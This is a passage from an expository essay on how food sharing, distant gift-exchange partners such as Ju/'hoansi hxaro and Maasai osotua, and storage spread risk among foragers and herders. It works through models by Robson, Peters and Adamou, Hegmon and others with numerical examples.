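They then let three populations of each kind compete for the same land. The populations with the widest sharing won unless well-fed children became more productive adults. In that case, the separate households won, after doing worse for the first century or so. Some of their children died when their mothers did, but those with a living mother and grandmother ate very well, became strong producers and fed their own children well. Wider sharing made these runs of good fortune rarer. This resembles the heritable risk that Heller and Robson describe, in which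 success passes from parents to children and speeds a population's growth.

The outcome changed when good food in childhood could raise adult production by roughly 30%. An effect of that size is possible, since a childhood nutrition programme in Guatemala raised men's wages by 46% decades later. But Lee and Boe acknowledge that it is unclear how such results apply to foragers.

Under unlimited sharing, everyone pooled all their food with the entire population, so a woman's survival past menopause made no difference to whether her grandchildren ate, and long life after menopause did not evolve. With fewer productive older people, the population could sustain only a low density.

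### People, family lines and types

A hunter's bad week may leave his family hungry, but it hardly affects the growth of a type with thousands of carriers, because their luck averages out even if nobody shares food.

A single family line has no such protection. Suppose that people have 1.05 surviving offspring on average (counting one parent per child), with each person's number drawn independently from a Poisson distribution. A line that starts with one person has about a 91% chance of eventually dying out. A type that starts with 1,000 such people is almost certain to survive and grows by about 5% a generation. If sharing made family sizes more even without raising the average, it would save some lines from extinction, but the type would grow no faster.

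Sharing food helps the type when it raises the average number of surviving offspring, which is likely because food has diminishing returns. Insurance against a parent's death helps in the same way, by letting more children survive.

Personal luck can affect a type's success if its members compete in small groups. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated individuals who each inherited a gamble and played it once in their lives. Points determined reproductive success, and every gamble paid 1 point on average. One gamble might pay 10 points with a 10% chance and nothing otherwise, while another paid 1 point for certain.

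In a population of 100, the average inherited chance of winning was 0.69 after 950 generations, compared with the 0.5 expected if selection favored neither safe nor risky gambles. Populations of 5,000 or more evolved little or no preference for safe gambles. But when Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 individuals into 128 groups of 128, caution evolved again, even if half of each group moved elsewhere every generation.

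Caution is an advantage in a small group because a member's number of offspring depends on his share of the group's total, and a big win raises that total. If one member of a group of 128 scores 10 and the others score 1 each, he has 10 of the group's 137 points. If the next generation also has 128 places, he has about 9.3 offspring instead of 10. With a 10% chance of winning, he averages 0.93 offspring, while a cautious member averages 1.

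The simulated groups had a fixed size, whereas real camps grow, shrink and split. Hintze and colleagues also found that caution evolved only when the gamble was a rare event with a large effect on reproduction. They suggest competition for mates as an example, but an ordinary day's hunting would not meet those conditions.

### Pooling resources that multiply

Pooling can also make holdings grow faster if they multiply, as livestock do. Suppose each herder's stock multiplies by 0.6 in a bad year and 1.5 in a good one, with equal chance and independently of other herders. A herder on his own loses about 5% a year in the long run, like the type that took the shared gamble with these odds. If two herders combine their stock every year and divide it equally, they lose only 0.2% a year. Three herders who do this gain 1.6% a year, although each herder's stock still faces the same odds.

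Peters and Adamou (2018), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, give a general formula. Write *m* for the average growth rate of a holding and *s* for the size of its random percentage swings. Over a long time, a separate holding grows at:

*m* − *s*²/2

This has the same form as the earlier approximation for the geometric mean. If *N* holders with independent luck continually pool and divide their holdings equally, the swings shrink to *s*/√*N* and each holding grows at:

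*m* − *s*²/(2*N*)

If the correlation between holders is *R*, the pooling formula for harvests also applies here, and growth becomes *m* − *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*R*)/(2*N*). The table uses *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.4 per year.

| Holders in the pool | Growth rate, correlation 0 | Size after 100 years at that rate | Growth rate, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.05 times | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.7 times | −0.002 |
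| 8 | 0.04 | 55 times | 0.019 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 148 times | 0.026 |

At a correlation above 0.625, even an unlimited pool would shrink.

Peters and Adamou assume that pooling uses up no resources and that nobody leaves. But they note that a partner who has just done well could raise his expected holding by keeping all his gains, so a real pool needs some way to stop lucky members from leaving. Trust between relatives might help, although their model does not include it.

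People also don't always divide things equally. Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion*, modelled people who pool only with their direct contacts. If chains of contacts link everyone, all holdings eventually grow at the same rate, and faster than they would separately. But people in some network positions can end up with much larger holdings than others, which slows everyone's growth because the total then depends more on the luck of a few. By their formula, if one member of a group of eight holds half of everything and the other seven split the rest equally, growth is 0.027 instead of 0.04, about the same as for three or four equal partners.

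Pooling with a less productive partner can leave a herder worse off. With *s* = 0.4, Peters and Adamou's formula implies that a herder gains by pooling with one such partner only if the partner's average growth rate is less than 0.08 below his own. Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, derive a similar condition for networks, where full pooling is stable only if everyone grows faster than the best member could alone. Kin selection might still favour supporting a less productive relative when this condition fails.

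### How this fits with Robson's result

Robson found that independent luck does not slow a type's growth, even without sharing. This seems to conflict with Peters and Adamou's model, in which independent luck slows the growth of every holding that stays outside a pool.

The two models follow different units. In Robson's, each child gets a separate draw of luck, so a family line with 100 members has 100 draws. In Peters and Adamou's, a holding has one draw at any moment, however large it is. In a herd of 100, the animals all do well or badly together, so their risk is aggregate for the herd, even if it is idiosyncratic for a region with thousands of herds. A family line would resemble a herd if all its members shared the same luck.

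The models also differ in whether the population or the length of time becomes infinite first. Suppose 1,000 herders never pool, and each herder's stock again multiplies by 0.6 or 1.5 each year. After 100 years, their expected total is 131 times their starting total. But more than half of that comes from herds with at least 71 good years, and only about one herd in 62,000 would be that lucky, so the actual total for 1,000 herds would nearly always be far smaller.

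With many millions of herds, some would be lucky enough to bring the total close to its expected value, but over 1,000 years even millions would be far too few. The total grows by 5% a year if the number of herds becomes infinite first, but if that number stays fixed while time becomes infinite, the total eventually shrinks at about 5% a year, as each herd does.

Models like Robson's take the first approach. Heller and Nehama, for example, assume an infinitely large population from the start. Peters and Adamou take the second approach.

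Robson's approach is usually better for analyzing an inherited attitude to risk with many thousands of carriers, because much of their luck is independent. Peters and Adamou's approach is better for analyzing the prospects of one herd, or of a small family line whose members live through the same good and bad times.

### Food that spoils and herds that breed

Sharing meat in a forager camp fits Peters and Adamou's model poorly. In the model, a larger holding this year produces larger gains next year. But a hunter who kills a zebra today has no better chance of killing one tomorrow, and his leftover meat doesn't grow. On Ache treks, families kept only about 1,500 to 2,000 calories of a honey, fruit or other non-meat harvest, even when it contained 20,000. Foragers gain from sharing mainly because food has diminishing returns, which is a different mechanism from the one in the model.

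Foragers' numbers do multiply, however, and Peters and Adamou note that the same mathematics can describe populations. If long shortages reduced births throughout one family line while sparing others, pooling between lines could raise each line's long-run growth. A few days without meat would have little effect on births. The model also has no limit on growth, whereas foragers run short of food as their numbers rise.

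Livestock fit Peters and Adamou's model more closely, because animals breed and drought or disease may kill a proportion of a herd, so gains and losses both depend on the herd's size. Peters and Adamou mention herds as one possible application, but they illustrate the model with simulations and do not test it on livestock records. Pasture also limits herds, so the benefit of pooling should be greatest for herders who are rebuilding their stock and have land to spare.

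### When relatives live in the same camp

Relatives who live together can help each other quickly, but the same disaster may strike them all. In the earlier example, a child with three possible carers had only a 1.8% chance of losing them all before age 20. If five percentage points of each carer's 26% chance of dying came from an epidemic that would kill all three, the chance of losing them all would rise to about 6%, and adding more carers from the same camp could never bring it below 5%.

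Lee and Boe's simulation leaves out epidemics and bad weather, so it probably overstates how well a local kin group protects its children. They mention an earlier model by Lee that did include shocks to a whole population. In that model, population size varied around its long-run level with a standard deviation of 7%, and the swings could last for centuries.

The danger is also greater for a type whose carriers are close relatives living in one place. Suppose 30 people carry a new inherited disposition, and each camp has a 10% chance per generation of a disaster that kills everyone in it. Each carrier faces the same risk however the 30 are divided among camps. But if they all live in one camp, the disposition has a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. If they live in ten camps with independent disasters, the chance of losing all of them in any one generation is one in ten billion.

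A type with carriers in thousands of camps is in little danger from a disaster in any one camp, so living with kin is riskiest for new or local types and for individual family lines. Forager bands are also less exposed to this risk than a single-family village would be, because most campmates are not close kin.

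## Distant partners, movement and storage

A camp that has found no food can't feed itself by sharing. Its members need food from another place or from an earlier time. Some foragers and herders keep partners in distant areas who will take them in or help them rebuild, and others live off food they stored when it was plentiful.

### Hxaro partners

The Ju/'hoansi kept up their distant partnerships through a system of gift exchange called hxaro. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described it in a 1977 dissertation and a 1982 chapter. In fieldwork between 1973 and 1975, she asked 59 adults to list their hxaro partners, then to bring out everything they owned and say who had given them each item.

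Hxaro partners gave each other gifts such as beads, arrows and clothing. Nobody fixed when a return gift was due or what it should be, though the exchange was roughly balanced over time. A steady flow of gifts showed that the partnership still held. Wiessner explains in *Connecting the connected* that people in need would pack up their families, move to a partner's camp and stay as long as necessary. Hxaro therefore moved people to food, which makes sense when the food is heavy and spoils quickly.

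The 59 adults had 955 partnerships, or about 16 each, within a radius of 200 km. At 25 km a day, the farthest partners were about eight days' walk away. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks*, give an average of 15, probably because they count only blood relatives, while Wiessner's 16 include one or two friends and in-laws. Husbands and wives hardly ever had the same partners, so a typical couple could turn to about 30 people.

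Young adults started with about 13 partners and took over others from their ageing parents. The number rose to about 24 when their first children were old enough to marry, then fell to about 12 in old age. Parents arranged marriages and used their partners to find suitable families, so the size of these networks reflects more than the risk of hunger.

The protection was uneven, since one person had only two partners and another had 42. Of 16 people whose parents had unusually wide networks, only seven had equally wide ones. According to Wiessner, attracting partners took social skill, a reputation for generosity and an ability to produce. The people who most needed hxaro, such as poor hunters, may therefore have had the fewest partners. But the Ju/'hoansi kept some disappointing partners, and one explained that "useless people often have good children".

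Wiessner reports that 93% of extended visits in two periods of census records were to hxaro partners, and that the average person spent 3.3 months a year in partners' camps. Wiessner and Huang put the average at 4.4 months. These figures are good evidence that the Ju/'hoansi regularly lived on other people's land, but they don't show how much of the visiting was due to hunger. Some parents travelled for a year or two looking for spouses for their children. Nearly all partners were also relatives, whom people might have visited without any exchange of gifts.

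### When food fails at home

Winterhalder cites Wiessner's 1982 account of an extreme local shortage in which sharing broke down and people who found food ate it discreetly. Families then dispersed to live with hxaro partners in areas where the shortage was less severe.

Both steps are consistent with risk pooling, since campmates can do little for each other when almost all of them are short of food, while partners elsewhere may still have plenty. But this is a single, severe case, so it can't show how bad a shortage has to be before campmates stop sharing.

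Dispersal also helped the hosts. Wiessner and Huang note that few Ju/'hoansi villages could support a large party for long. If six families of five all moved to the same camp of 30, they would double the number of people living off its land. If each family went to a different camp of that size, each host camp would grow by only a sixth, and the visitors would hunt and gather for themselves and their hosts. Because husbands and wives had different partners in different places, a family usually had a choice of destinations.

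This is a clear example of people turning aggregate risk into idiosyncratic risk. While the six families stay together, a local drought reduces the food available to all of them. Once they scatter, one may reach a good area while another reaches a poor one. If each new area independently had a 10% chance of failing, all six would fail together only one time in a million.

### Rights to use other people's land

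Moving doesn't help a group if the people already living in a place turn newcomers away. Winterhalder, drawing on work by Smith (1988), Smith and Boyd (1990) and Wiessner, describes movement and mutual access to land as a regional form of sharing. This sharing can protect a group from long-lasting changes in the food supply across its whole usual foraging area.

Ju/'hoansi territories contained enough food and water for a band in an average year, which implies that in some years they did not. Each person inherited access to the territories of both parents, so a couple might have rights in as many as four. People strengthened their claim to a territory by gathering relatives who had the same rights and living there with them.

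Hosts can gain from letting others in because of diminishing returns. Suppose, as before, that a person's first kilogram of food in a day is worth 10 points, the second 5 and the third 2. Two bands of equal size have separate territories, each providing 3 kg per person a day in a good year and 1 kg in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely. If both bands stay at home, each person gets 17 points a day in good years and 10 in bad ones, an average of 13.5.

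Suppose that a band having a bad year can join a neighbour having a good one. Everyone then eats 2 kg, worth 15 points. The hosts lose 2 points and the visitors gain 5. Since each band is host in a quarter of years and visitor in another quarter, everyone's average rises to 14.25. The calculation assumes that visitors add nothing to the harvest. If a good territory has more food than its owners have time to collect, the hosts lose less to visitors who feed themselves.

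The exchange isn't worthwhile for the hosts if their territory does better every year, because they would never need the favour returned. It also doesn't help either band if their bad years always coincide. Mutual access should therefore work best between places that are about equally good on average but fail at different times. Kinship may extend access, since people might admit hungry relatives even when they expect nothing back.

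### How hxaro declined

By 1997, the average number of hxaro partners had fallen to half its 1974 level. By 2018, few people knew anything about hxaro except from stories. Wiessner and Huang attribute the decline mainly to permanent settlement and money. Wild food near a permanent village soon runs out, so long-term visitors can no longer gather much of their own, and hosts have to buy food for them.

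They also argue that giving away cash is a greater sacrifice than sharing surplus meat. A hunter with more meat than his family can eat gives up little when he feeds a neighbour, but a person who gives away money gives up something equally useful to himself. Cash is also a form of storage as well as income, because money he doesn't need today can pay for next month's food.

A larger share of gifts now comes from close relatives and from people in the same village. Distant relatives and non-relatives gave 23% of the gifts that people owned in 1974, but only 1% in 2018. The share from within the same village rose from 35% to 45%. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier records come from Botswana and the later ones from Namibia, and a border fence has since cut off some movement. But if these gifts still indicate who would help in an emergency, people now depend more on others who are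 likely to suffer the same local shocks.

### Osotua and gifts without debt

The Maasai, who herd livestock in East Africa, have partnerships called osotua, literally "umbilical cord". According to *In Case of Apocalypse, Follow These 7 Steps*, partners give only when asked, and may ask only when in genuine need, for example after disease or theft has reduced their herds. The rules are unwritten but strict, and the Maasai consider the bond sacred. A gift made on request to a partner in need, without creating a debt, is called a need-based transfer.

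Researchers studied several societies, ran laboratory experiments and used computer simulations to find out when generosity toward people in need could evolve. They found that people among the Maasai and in Fiji's kerekere system gave without expecting anything back, although the researchers had thought people would help mostly when the help could later be returned.

A simple calculation shows what one such partner is worth. Suppose that each year a herder has a 10% chance of a loss that will ruin him unless someone helps. On his own, he has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Give him one partner who can always restore his herd, unless the partner suffers a ruinous loss in the same year. (The example assumes that both herds recover fully before the next year.) The chance that the pair gets through ten years then depends on the correlation between their losses:

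| Correlation between the partners' losses | Both struck in a given year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% |

One partner more than doubles the herder's chances if their losses are independent, but adds nothing if they always lose animals together. Theft often affects one herd at a time, while drought usually affects neighbours together, so a partner on distant pasture would be much more useful against drought.

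The no-debt rule matters when losses come close together. If a herder had to repay one gift before asking for another, and repayment took three years, he would have a 27% chance of another ruinous loss before he finished, and he would have no insurance against it. A no-debt rule avoids this but makes false requests tempting, which is presumably why osotua partners insist on genuine need. Herds are also difficult to hide, which makes false requests easier to detect.

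*Design principles for risk-pooling systems* (Cronk and Aktipis, 2021) lists seven principles that make risk pooling effective. Four concern how partners judge and handle requests: nobody has to repay, participants agree on what counts as need, resources are visible, and people can choose their partners. The other three are more relevant to shocks that strike many people at once.

One principle is that the network should be large enough to cover the scale of the risks. Where partners live matters as well as how many there are, since partners in separate camps protect a forager from a local storm much better than extra campmates do. Sixteen hxaro partners spread across 200 km fit the principle well, as long as the bad conditions cover a smaller area.

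Another rule is that participants should help others only after meeting their own needs. When drought has reduced every herd in the network, nobody has animals to spare and the gifts stop. The rule can't make up for a shared loss, but it prevents a herder who has just enough from ruining himself for a partner he probably can't save. The Ju/'hoansi who ate discreetly during the shortage also put their own needs first, although they did so by hiding food and not by agreement.

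The last is that the pool should cover only unpredictable needs. Everyone in a region may go short in the same months of every dry season, and if they all made requests then, nobody could grant them. People can prepare for shortages like these.

The principles are in some tension, because the wider a network is, the more its members have to take each other's need on trust. People can easily see whether a neighbour's herd has shrunk, but checking on a partner a week's walk away is much harder. Hxaro may have eased this problem because people in need came in person and stayed for months, so their hosts could see what they had and how hard they worked.

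### Storing food

Storage lets a forager pool food over time, with seven of his own trips taking the place of trips by seven foragers. The correlation in the pooling formula is then between his returns on different days. If a storm keeps the whole camp from foraging for a day, sharing among campmates cannot make up for the lost food, but a forager who stores food loses only one of the seven days he is pooling.

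However, a hunter who relies on storage has nothing to draw on until his first kill, while campmates who pool their food can eat from whichever hunt succeeds that day. At the Hadza rate of 0.034 large animals a day, a hunter has a 79% chance of killing nothing in seven trips, and he would need 67 trips to have a 90% chance of at least one kill. An Ache hunter who succeeds half the time would almost never fail seven times in a row, so storage would suit him better. Winterhalder identifies these long runs of poor eating as one of the drawbacks of saving alone.

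Stored food also spoils, but the losses have to be severe before saving becomes pointless. Suppose a hunter brings home 14 kg of meat, sets aside 2 kg for each of seven days, and loses a tenth of what remains in storage each day. He eats only about 10.4 kg, a quarter less than he brought home. But if the value of a day's food is the square root of the amount, the meat is worth 8.5 points over the week, compared with 3.7 if he could eat it all on the first day. Storage would work much less well in a hot climate, where meat may rot completely within a few days.

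Winterhalder observes that storing food seems prudent to the saver but looks like hoarding to his hungry companions. If they can take some of what he stores, saving gives him little protection, and he might as well share the meat while it is fresh and hope for something in return.

Recent Ju/'hoansi spending shows how people try to keep savings for themselves. Wiessner and Huang recorded what people did with 188 payments soon after payday. In 67 cases (36%), the recipient decided not to share any money that time. People with regular incomes often ran up large shop debts, partly to buy furniture, appliances and other goods. Wiessner and Huang add that debt shielded pensioners from requests by anyone except their children and grandchildren, because a person who owes money can honestly say he has none to give.

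When everyone has a surplus at the same time, as in the salmon runs and acorn harvests for which Winterhalder expects people to rely on storage, neighbours are less of a problem because they have less need to ask for each other's food. This may also help explain why daily sharing is less common in societies that store food.

### Meeting one's own needs first

Hegmon's simulation of Hopi farmers, in which limited sharing did better than full pooling, also allowed for storage. Hopi custom obliges people to share with other households, lineages and clans, and farmers plant maize in several places with different growing conditions. The table lists her 20-year results and adds the constant yearly chance of failure that would produce each one.

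| Rule | Households surviving 20 years | Chance of failure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole harvest | 46% | 3.8% |
| Pool everything and divide it equally | 73% | 1.6% |
| Meet own needs, help neighbours from the surplus, store the rest | 92% | 0.4% |

Hegmon concluded that "a little sharing is better than a lot". Suppose, for example, that ten households each need 10 sacks of maize to survive, and that in one bad year they harvest 14, 13, 12, 11, 11, 10, 9, 8, 5 and 1. If each household keeps its own harvest, six survive. Equal division would give each household 9.4 sacks, and none would survive.

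If households meet their own needs first, five of them have 11 sacks to spare between them. Eight of these are enough to save the households that harvested 9, 8 and 5. The last household needs nine more sacks and only three remain, so nine of the ten households survive.

Helping only from the surplus would also have saved as many households as equal division in a better year. If every household had harvested one more sack, the average would have been 10.4, and the surplus of 17 sacks would have covered the shortfall of 13. Either rule would then have saved all ten households. In general, the total surplus covers the total shortfall whenever the average harvest meets the average need. In a single year, therefore, helping only from the surplus never saves fewer households than equal division, as long as people give away as much of it as their neighbours need.

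This depends on a strict threshold between survival and ruin. A household with 9.4 sacks instead of 10 would probably go hungry for a few weeks and recover, so equal division might save everyone, including the family with one sack.

Storage may also account for some of the 92%. Winterhalder mentions stores only when describing the most successful rule, under which households kept whatever their neighbours didn't need. In the better year above, four sacks would have been left for the next harvest. The simulation therefore supports a combination of limited sharing and storage, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

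### Hoarding for a winter of unknown length

Animals that store food have to decide how much to store. Bergstrom (2014), in *On the evolution of hoarding, risk-taking, and wealth distribution*, applies evolutionary theory about idiosyncratic and environmental risks to this problem and considers the implications for human attitudes to risk. In what he calls the squirrel's dilemma, a large hoard protects a squirrel from a long winter, but spending more of the autumn gathering raises its chance of meeting a predator. The length of the winter is an aggregate risk because it is the same for every squirrel in the area.

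An example with invented numbers shows how selection might act. Suppose that one winter in five is long. A squirrel with a small hoard leaves two offspring on average after a short winter and none after a long one. Predators kill more of the large hoarders in autumn, so a squirrel with a large hoard leaves only 1.2 on average, whether the winter is short or long. A type may consist of small hoarders, large hoarders or a mixture. The last column shows how much each type multiplies over four short winters and one long one.

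| Members with large hoards | Growth factor, short winter | Growth factor, long winter | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| All | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Small hoarders have more offspring on average than large hoarders, 1.6 a year compared with 1.2. But a type made up only of small hoarders dies out in the first long winter. A type made up only of large hoarders is safe but grows slowly, and a type that is half small hoarders and half large hoarders outgrows every other mixture. If each squirrel had its own independent chance of a long winter, the type made up only of small hoarders would grow fastest, multiplying by about 10.5 in five years.

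A related paper on the same problem, *Storage for Good Times and Bad*, argues that natural selection is likely to produce random differences in attitudes toward systemic (aggregate) risk among genetically identical individuals. In its example, the best mixture includes squirrels with the same genes that store different amounts of food. Those with small hoards die in a long winter, but their relatives with large hoards survive and pass on the shared genes. Heller and Nehama similarly conclude that differences in people's risk aversion can raise a population's long-run growth.

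The argument is weaker if animals can tell in autumn what kind of winter is coming, since they would do better to adjust their hoards to it than to vary them at random. People can also watch the weather, ask older people about past famines and change their plans. But some part of next winter is always unpredictable, so a group might still do better if its members didn't all prepare in the same way.

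Equal sharing would remove the benefit of these differences when it was most needed. Suppose a long winter requires 10 units of food, and half the squirrels have 10 and half have 5. If they pooled their hoards, each would have 7.5 and all would die. The large hoarders keep the type alive only because they don't share, just as Hegmon's households did best when they fed themselves first.

### Droughts, epidemics and lost land

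Wiessner and Huang say that hxaro worked because population and environment varied enough within the region. A drought across the whole 200 km would have left partners as hungry as their visitors, and rights to use their land would have been worth little.

Stores can help in a regional drought, but only until they run out. Suppose people can store enough for one bad year and then need a good year to refill their stores. If one year in ten is bad and bad years come independently, a second bad year in a row will exhaust the stores about once in a century. If half of all bad years are followed by another, this happens roughly five times as often. Neither partners nor stores can make up for a shortage that lasts several years in several places.

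Visiting may make some dangers worse, such as disease. A family that leaves a hungry camp can infect its hosts, and chains of hxaro partners ran for hundreds of kilometres. Visits that spread the burden of a local food shortage could therefore also turn a local epidemic into a regional one, unless people stopped visiting when they heard about the illness.

Shared losses can also have causes other than weather. The Ju/'hoansi of Nyae Nyae, in Namibia, lost over two-thirds of their traditional land to a game park and to Herero people returning to the country. Hunting and gathering now provide only 15 to 30% of their subsistence income. Partners within the area could do little to help, because they had lost the same land.

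Families now depend partly on wages and partly on the Namibian government, which provides relief food and pays old people N$1,300 a month (about US$70 to 80). The government can pay pensions even in a year when every village in Nyae Nyae is short of food, so the Ju/'hoansi now belong, in effect, to a much wider pool than hxaro gave them. This wider pool has not ended serious seasonal hunger.

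## The risk attitudes that selection favours in people who share

If a forager shares food, or has partners to visit in a bad season, what he eats varies less than what he catches. Selection acts on risk-taking mainly through what people and their children eat. Sharing should therefore change which risks are worth taking while foraging.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

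1. Food has diminishing returns, so a hungry day costs more than an equally large surplus gains.
2. In a pool of *N* people who divide everything equally, each member bears only one *N*th of his own gamble. The rest falls on the others, and he takes on a small part of each of theirs.
3. When people's luck is independent, selection favours the choice that gives the most offspring on average.

People who share should therefore accept some gambles with a higher average harvest that a lone forager should refuse. A lone forager can get a steady diet only by choosing steady foods, even if they yield less. A sharer already gets much of that steadiness from the pooled food, so he has less reason to choose lower-yielding foods for it.

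The first premise is an assumption, though a common one in models of foraging. The second is arithmetic, and Robson and Robalino derive the third for large populations. They derive their rule for people who live on the results of their own gambles, so the conclusion is an inference from all three premises.

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) treats diminishing returns and variation in offspring numbers as two independent reasons why selection favours safe choices. Sharing food within a camp weakens only the first reason.

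Sharing also doesn't make people want risk for its own sake. In Okasha's example, an animal can have 5 units of food for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9. If the value of food is the square root of its amount, the certain 5 units are worth 2.24 points and the gamble is worth 2.00. Two gamblers who share equally get 2.12 points each, and in a very large pool this approaches 2.24 but never exceeds it. Sharers should therefore be nearly indifferent between foods with the same average yield, and choose the riskier one only if it yields more on average.

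### Safe prey and risky prey

Suppose safe prey yields 3 units of food every day, while risky prey yields 16 units one day in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 4 a day. The value of a day's food is again its square root. A lone forager averages 1.73 points a day from safe prey and 1.00 from risky prey, so he should choose the safe prey even though it provides a quarter less food on average.

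The table shows what happens when foragers with independent luck share equally. In the last two columns, the foragers may hunt different prey.

| People in the pool | All hunt safe prey | All hunt risky prey | Best number hunting risky prey | Points with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2 | 1.76 |
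| 5 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 4 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 5 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 1.84 | 7 | 1.86 |

If all members must make the same choice, safe prey is still better in a pool of five, and risky prey becomes better at six. But a pool of three already gains if one member hunts risky prey while the other two hunt safe prey.

A division of labour remains useful in larger pools. If all six members hunt risky prey, nobody eats on 18% of days. If one of them switches to safe prey, the average harvest per person falls from 4 units to 3.83, but when the other five all fail, everyone still gets half a unit, which is worth 0.71 points. In many forager camps, the people who dig roots or collect shellfish may provide this safe food, which would leave the hunters freer to take risks.

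The example depends heavily on hunters' luck being independent. If all hunts succeed or fail together, risky prey is worth 1.00 point to each member when everyone hunts it, whatever the size of the pool, so safe prey is always better. For cases in between, suppose that on some days every hunt has the same result and on the rest luck is independent. The correlation between hunters then equals the share of days of the first kind. At a correlation of 0.16, the figure estimated earlier for Ache hunters, the pool needs ten people instead of six for risky prey to be better. Above about 0.27, safe prey is better however large the pool is.

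Even with perfectly correlated luck, one risk-taker in a pool of six raises everyone from 1.73 points to 1.75, because the other five bring in safe food. With three risk-takers, the figure falls to 1.69. Heller and Nehama found a similar advantage in a mixture of bold and cautious people, but theirs appears over generations, while everyone in the pool benefits at the next meal.

Sharing food equally also makes it easier to agree on how many hunters should take risks. Everyone eats the same amount, so everyone prefers the same number, provided that risky and safe hunting take the same effort and earn the same respect.

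### Why a gamble's own variance matters less in a pool

Under a simple rule that Winterhalder and colleagues describe as common in economics, the value of an uncertain food supply is its average minus a constant *k* times its variance, where *k* measures how much a person dislikes variation. Suppose one member of a pool switches to a riskier food that yields *g* more on average and has variance *v*. Let *c* be its covariance with each other member's harvest, which is the correlation between the two harvests times their standard deviations.

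Everyone's average intake rises by *g*/*N*, and the variance of everyone's intake rises by (*v* + 2(*N* − 1)*c*)/*N*². After multiplying through by *N*, the switch is worthwhile if:

*g* > *kv*/*N* + 2*kc*(*N* − 1)/*N*

The first term on the right is the loss from the gamble's own variance, and it shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The second is the loss from the gamble's covariance with the rest of the harvest, and it grows towards 2*kc*.

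In the prey example, *g* is 1 and *v* is 48. For someone who eats about 3 units a day and values food at the square root of its amount, *k* is roughly 1/12. The table shows the two losses when everyone else already hunts risky prey. The switch is worthwhile only if these losses add up to less than 1.

| People in the pool | Cost of own variance | Cost of covariance, correlation 0 | Cost of covariance, correlation 0.3 |
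|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

A member of a pool of eight should therefore take the gamble if hunters' luck is independent, but not if the correlation is 0.3. The rule is only approximate for gambles this large, so it doesn't reproduce the exact switching points in the prey example.

Economists found the same pattern in public spending. The Arrow-Lind theorem, named after a 1970 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, concerns an uncertain government project whose costs and benefits fall on a large number of people. Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, extended it to people whose other income is connected with the project's success. As each person's share shrinks, the discount he applies to the project for risk, per unit of return, approaches:

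−cov(*u′*(*y*), *z*) / E[*u′*(*y*)]

Here *z* is the project's return, *y* is the person's other income, *u′*(*y*) is the value to that person of one more unit of income, and E means the average. The project's own variance no longer appears in the formula. People should value the project at its average return if that return is independent of their other income, and at less if it does badly when they are already poor.

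People with a small share in a risky project should value it at more than its average return if it does well when their other income is low. Magill did not discuss foragers, but a hunter's contribution to a large pool is similar to such a share, with the other members' harvests as the rest of each person's income. A pool can therefore benefit from an unreliable food with a low average yield, as long as it tends to be plentiful when hunting fails.

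Magill also notes that spreading the risk does not help when the project is people's only income. Dividing a hunter's risk into small shares therefore protects people only if they have other food. In the square-root example, if six people live entirely on one hunter, his risky prey is worth 58% as much to each of them as his safe prey would be, the same as if he lived alone.

### How long a person can wait for food

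The prey example assumes that every day's food counts separately. Winterhalder and colleagues point out that the value of an outcome depends on how long a person has to live with it. For example, going without water for six hours is very different from going without it for six days.

If a hunter could use body fat to even out his food over a week, his week would work like a pool of seven independent hunts. Risky prey would be worth 1.81 points a day to him even if he shared with nobody, compared with 1.73 for safe prey, so sharing would add little to his willingness to gamble. Small children can't wait as long for food, so a parent may have to be more cautious than his own reserves require. Sharing should make more difference the more quickly hunger does harm.

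Diminishing returns can also fail when food is very scarce. If a person needs 5 units a day, safe prey never provides enough, but a lone hunter of risky prey gets enough one day in four. If a very large number of these hunters, with independent luck, shared their catch equally, each would get 4 units every day and nobody would have enough.

*Risk-sensitive foraging and the evolution of cooperative breeding and reproductive skew* (Poethke and Liebig 2008) models animals that pool food over a whole breeding season. An animal needs a minimum amount of food to breed, and above that minimum it can raise more young with more food, up to a limit. For pairs that share equally, pooling helps most when the minimum is low and extra food soon stops increasing the number of young. If extra food brings increasing returns over most of the range of amounts the animals are likely to get, equal sharing can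 leave both partners worse off.

Sharing can favour safe foods over risky ones when one partner uses all the food to breed. Suppose each partner independently finds 4 or 8 units, with equal chance, and breeding takes 10. Neither could breed alone or under equal sharing, but one could breed in three seasons out of four by taking all the food. If each reliably found 6 units, one could breed every season. Most families in a forager camp have children of their own, so equal sharing is probably the better model for them, but the example shows that the effect of sharing on risk attitudes depends on how people divide the food.

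### Choices made once and choices made every day

The third premise assumes that luck is independent, but campmates hunt in the same weather and so can all have a bad day together. Selection favours extra caution about luck that people share over a lifetime, but not necessarily about a shared bad day.

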